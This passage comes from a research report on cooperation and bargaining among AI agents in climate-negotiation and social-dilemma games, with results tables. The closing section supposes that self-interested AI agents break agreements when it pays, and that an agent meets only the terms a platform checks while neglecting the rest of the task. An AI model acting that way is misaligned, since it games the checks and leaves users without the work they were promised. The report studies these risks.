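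|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 percent | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 percent | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 percent | 0.60 |

Llama and GPT-4o contributed with little or no punishment, while the Danish agents did much better with a fine than without one. These results do not necessarily conflict. Both language models chose the group with sanctions more than 97 percent of the time, so the threat of punishment may have influenced them even if they rarely used it. They may also have contributed by default, as the models did in the climate game at zero risk.

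Punishment also costs the group four tokens each time, one from the punisher and three from the target. Llama's contributions would have earned each player about 51 tokens per round, but punishment reduced this to about 47. GPT-4o contributed less and earned slightly more, 48 tokens. The Danish fine avoids part of this cost because no country has to pay to impose it.

o1-mini is an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that several such models cooperated poorly, which suggested that reasoning leads to free-riding. A newer benchmark complicates this conclusion. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, all the newer models almost always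 defected, whether or not they used reasoning. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instruction to maximise points may explain part of the difference, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal.

### Which rules make language models cooperate?

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation rational for selfish players:

- With repetition, the same players meet for five rounds on average and remember recent moves.
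- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a partner's record.
- With mediation, players can let a mediator with a publicly known plan act for them.
- With contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A mediator for the two-country game could set both countries' mitigation rates at 0.6 if both delegate, and set the rate at 0.3 for a country that delegates alone. A country that refused to delegate would then get 0.721 instead of 0.748. This resembles a conditional commitment, except that the mediator carries it out.

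The next table uses the earlier scale, from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates). "After selection" shows the result when higher-earning models spread through a simulated population and the others declined.

| Mechanism | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| Reputation | 23 to 32 percent | not measured |
| Repetition | 59 percent | 99 percent |
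| Mediation | 70 percent | 100 percent |
| Contracts | 80 percent | 100 percent |

These results support the MARL finding that self-interested agents often need a rule that makes cooperation in their interest. They also suggest that reputation, which the Paris Agreement partly relies on, may be a weak substitute for such a rule with these models.

The result for repetition is harder to reconcile with the Danish experiment. The Danish agents interacted for 70 years, yet they did not overcome free-riding without fines. But the language models faced simpler games with quick feedback, and they probably knew from their training data about strategies such as repaying cooperation with cooperation. The Danish agents had to discover such strategies themselves, and the effects of their actions arrived years later.

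Agents benefited unequally from contracts. The version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114 percent on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 45 percent. Christoffersen and colleagues also found, in theory, that the agent that proposes the contract keeps the whole gain.

Selection does not always help cooperation. In the climate game played by Huynh and colleagues, players in the same group share an outcome, so whoever pays least earns most. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At 90 percent risk, groups then reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when the researchers chose models at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured Gemini, which paid its exact share. So if users switch to whichever AI agent earns most, the effect on cooperation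 may depend on both the rules and the population size.

### Bargaining in words

A RICE-N region's name has no effect on its behavior, but a language model may behave differently when a prompt calls it an industrialist. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, gave small Qwen, Llama and Mistral models the roles of industrialist, government, activist and citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs made it an equilibrium for the industrialist to pollute and everyone else to do nothing.

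When the prompt described each role's motives, groups almost never reached that equilibrium, even when they could see the full payoff table. The Qwen models reached it 65 to 90 percent of the time once the researchers removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs. But the same change cut the larger Qwen model's success at reaching the green equilibrium in the other scenarios from 96 to 17 percent. A simulation with language models could therefore show cooperation because of how its author described the countries, regardless of the incentives.

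Language models can also bargain badly. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between buyers and sellers with five leading models. The most successful model opened with demanding offers, then made measured concessions, and it won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both counts. Some models accepted deals that lost them money, or failed to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides.

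Trained RICE-N regions also accepted agreements that left them worse off, but probably for a different reason. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the language models' mistakes to earlier training that rewards agreeableness. The highest-rate rule in RICE-N instead gives regions little evidence that refusing an offer helps. In both cases, an observer who counted only accepted deals would mistake poor bargaining for cooperation.

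Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller Qwen models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but reduced the share, because the models got the same reward for sensibly walking away as for accepting a bad deal.

Bargaining involves more than price. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams built agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in situations such as haggling and organising workers. The agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Country agents that exchange only numbers never have to persuade others.

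### What may carry over to AI agents now in use

The effect of incentives is the most likely to carry over to other AI agents. Any agent that pursues its own payoff may break an agreement if it gains more by doing so than by keeping it. Language models may sometimes cooperate anyway, but experiments by Huynh and by Tewolde suggest that users cannot rely on this when they tell a model to look after its own interests.

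Lessons about enforcement may be easier to apply to AI agents than to governments. An online platform can hold a deposit and deduct a fine automatically, which no international authority can do to a state. But a platform can enforce only the terms it can check, so an AI agent could meet those terms and neglect the rest of the task, as the Danish agents can when an agreement covers only methane.

RICE-N uses one neural network for all regions, and many deployed agents are likewise copies of the same model. Copies may coordinate easily because they share the same tendencies, or they may all fail in the same way, as the Qwen players did in the last round.

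Results that depend on how small networks learn are less likely to carry over to language models. A deployed language model does not normally try random actions to see what happens. If such exploration caused the Danish agents to make modest promises under a high fine, the same fine might not have that effect on a language model. But language models make other mistakes. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o recognise the best action and still choose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". A model that breaks agreements by accident could also have good reason to promise less when fines are high.

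The deep cuts that RICE-N's action masks produced probably depend on agents that accept offers almost at random. A language model is unlikely to do that, but an overly agreeable one could accept a bad offer and be bound by it.

None of these language-model experiments used RICE-N or the Danish environment. Running the Danish negotiation with language models would take fairly little computation, since four countries making three rounds of decisions a year for 70 years need only 840 responses per run. Researchers could repeat the runs without a fine and with each of the three sizes of fine. If the models also promised less under the highest fine, random exploration during training could not be the only explanation.
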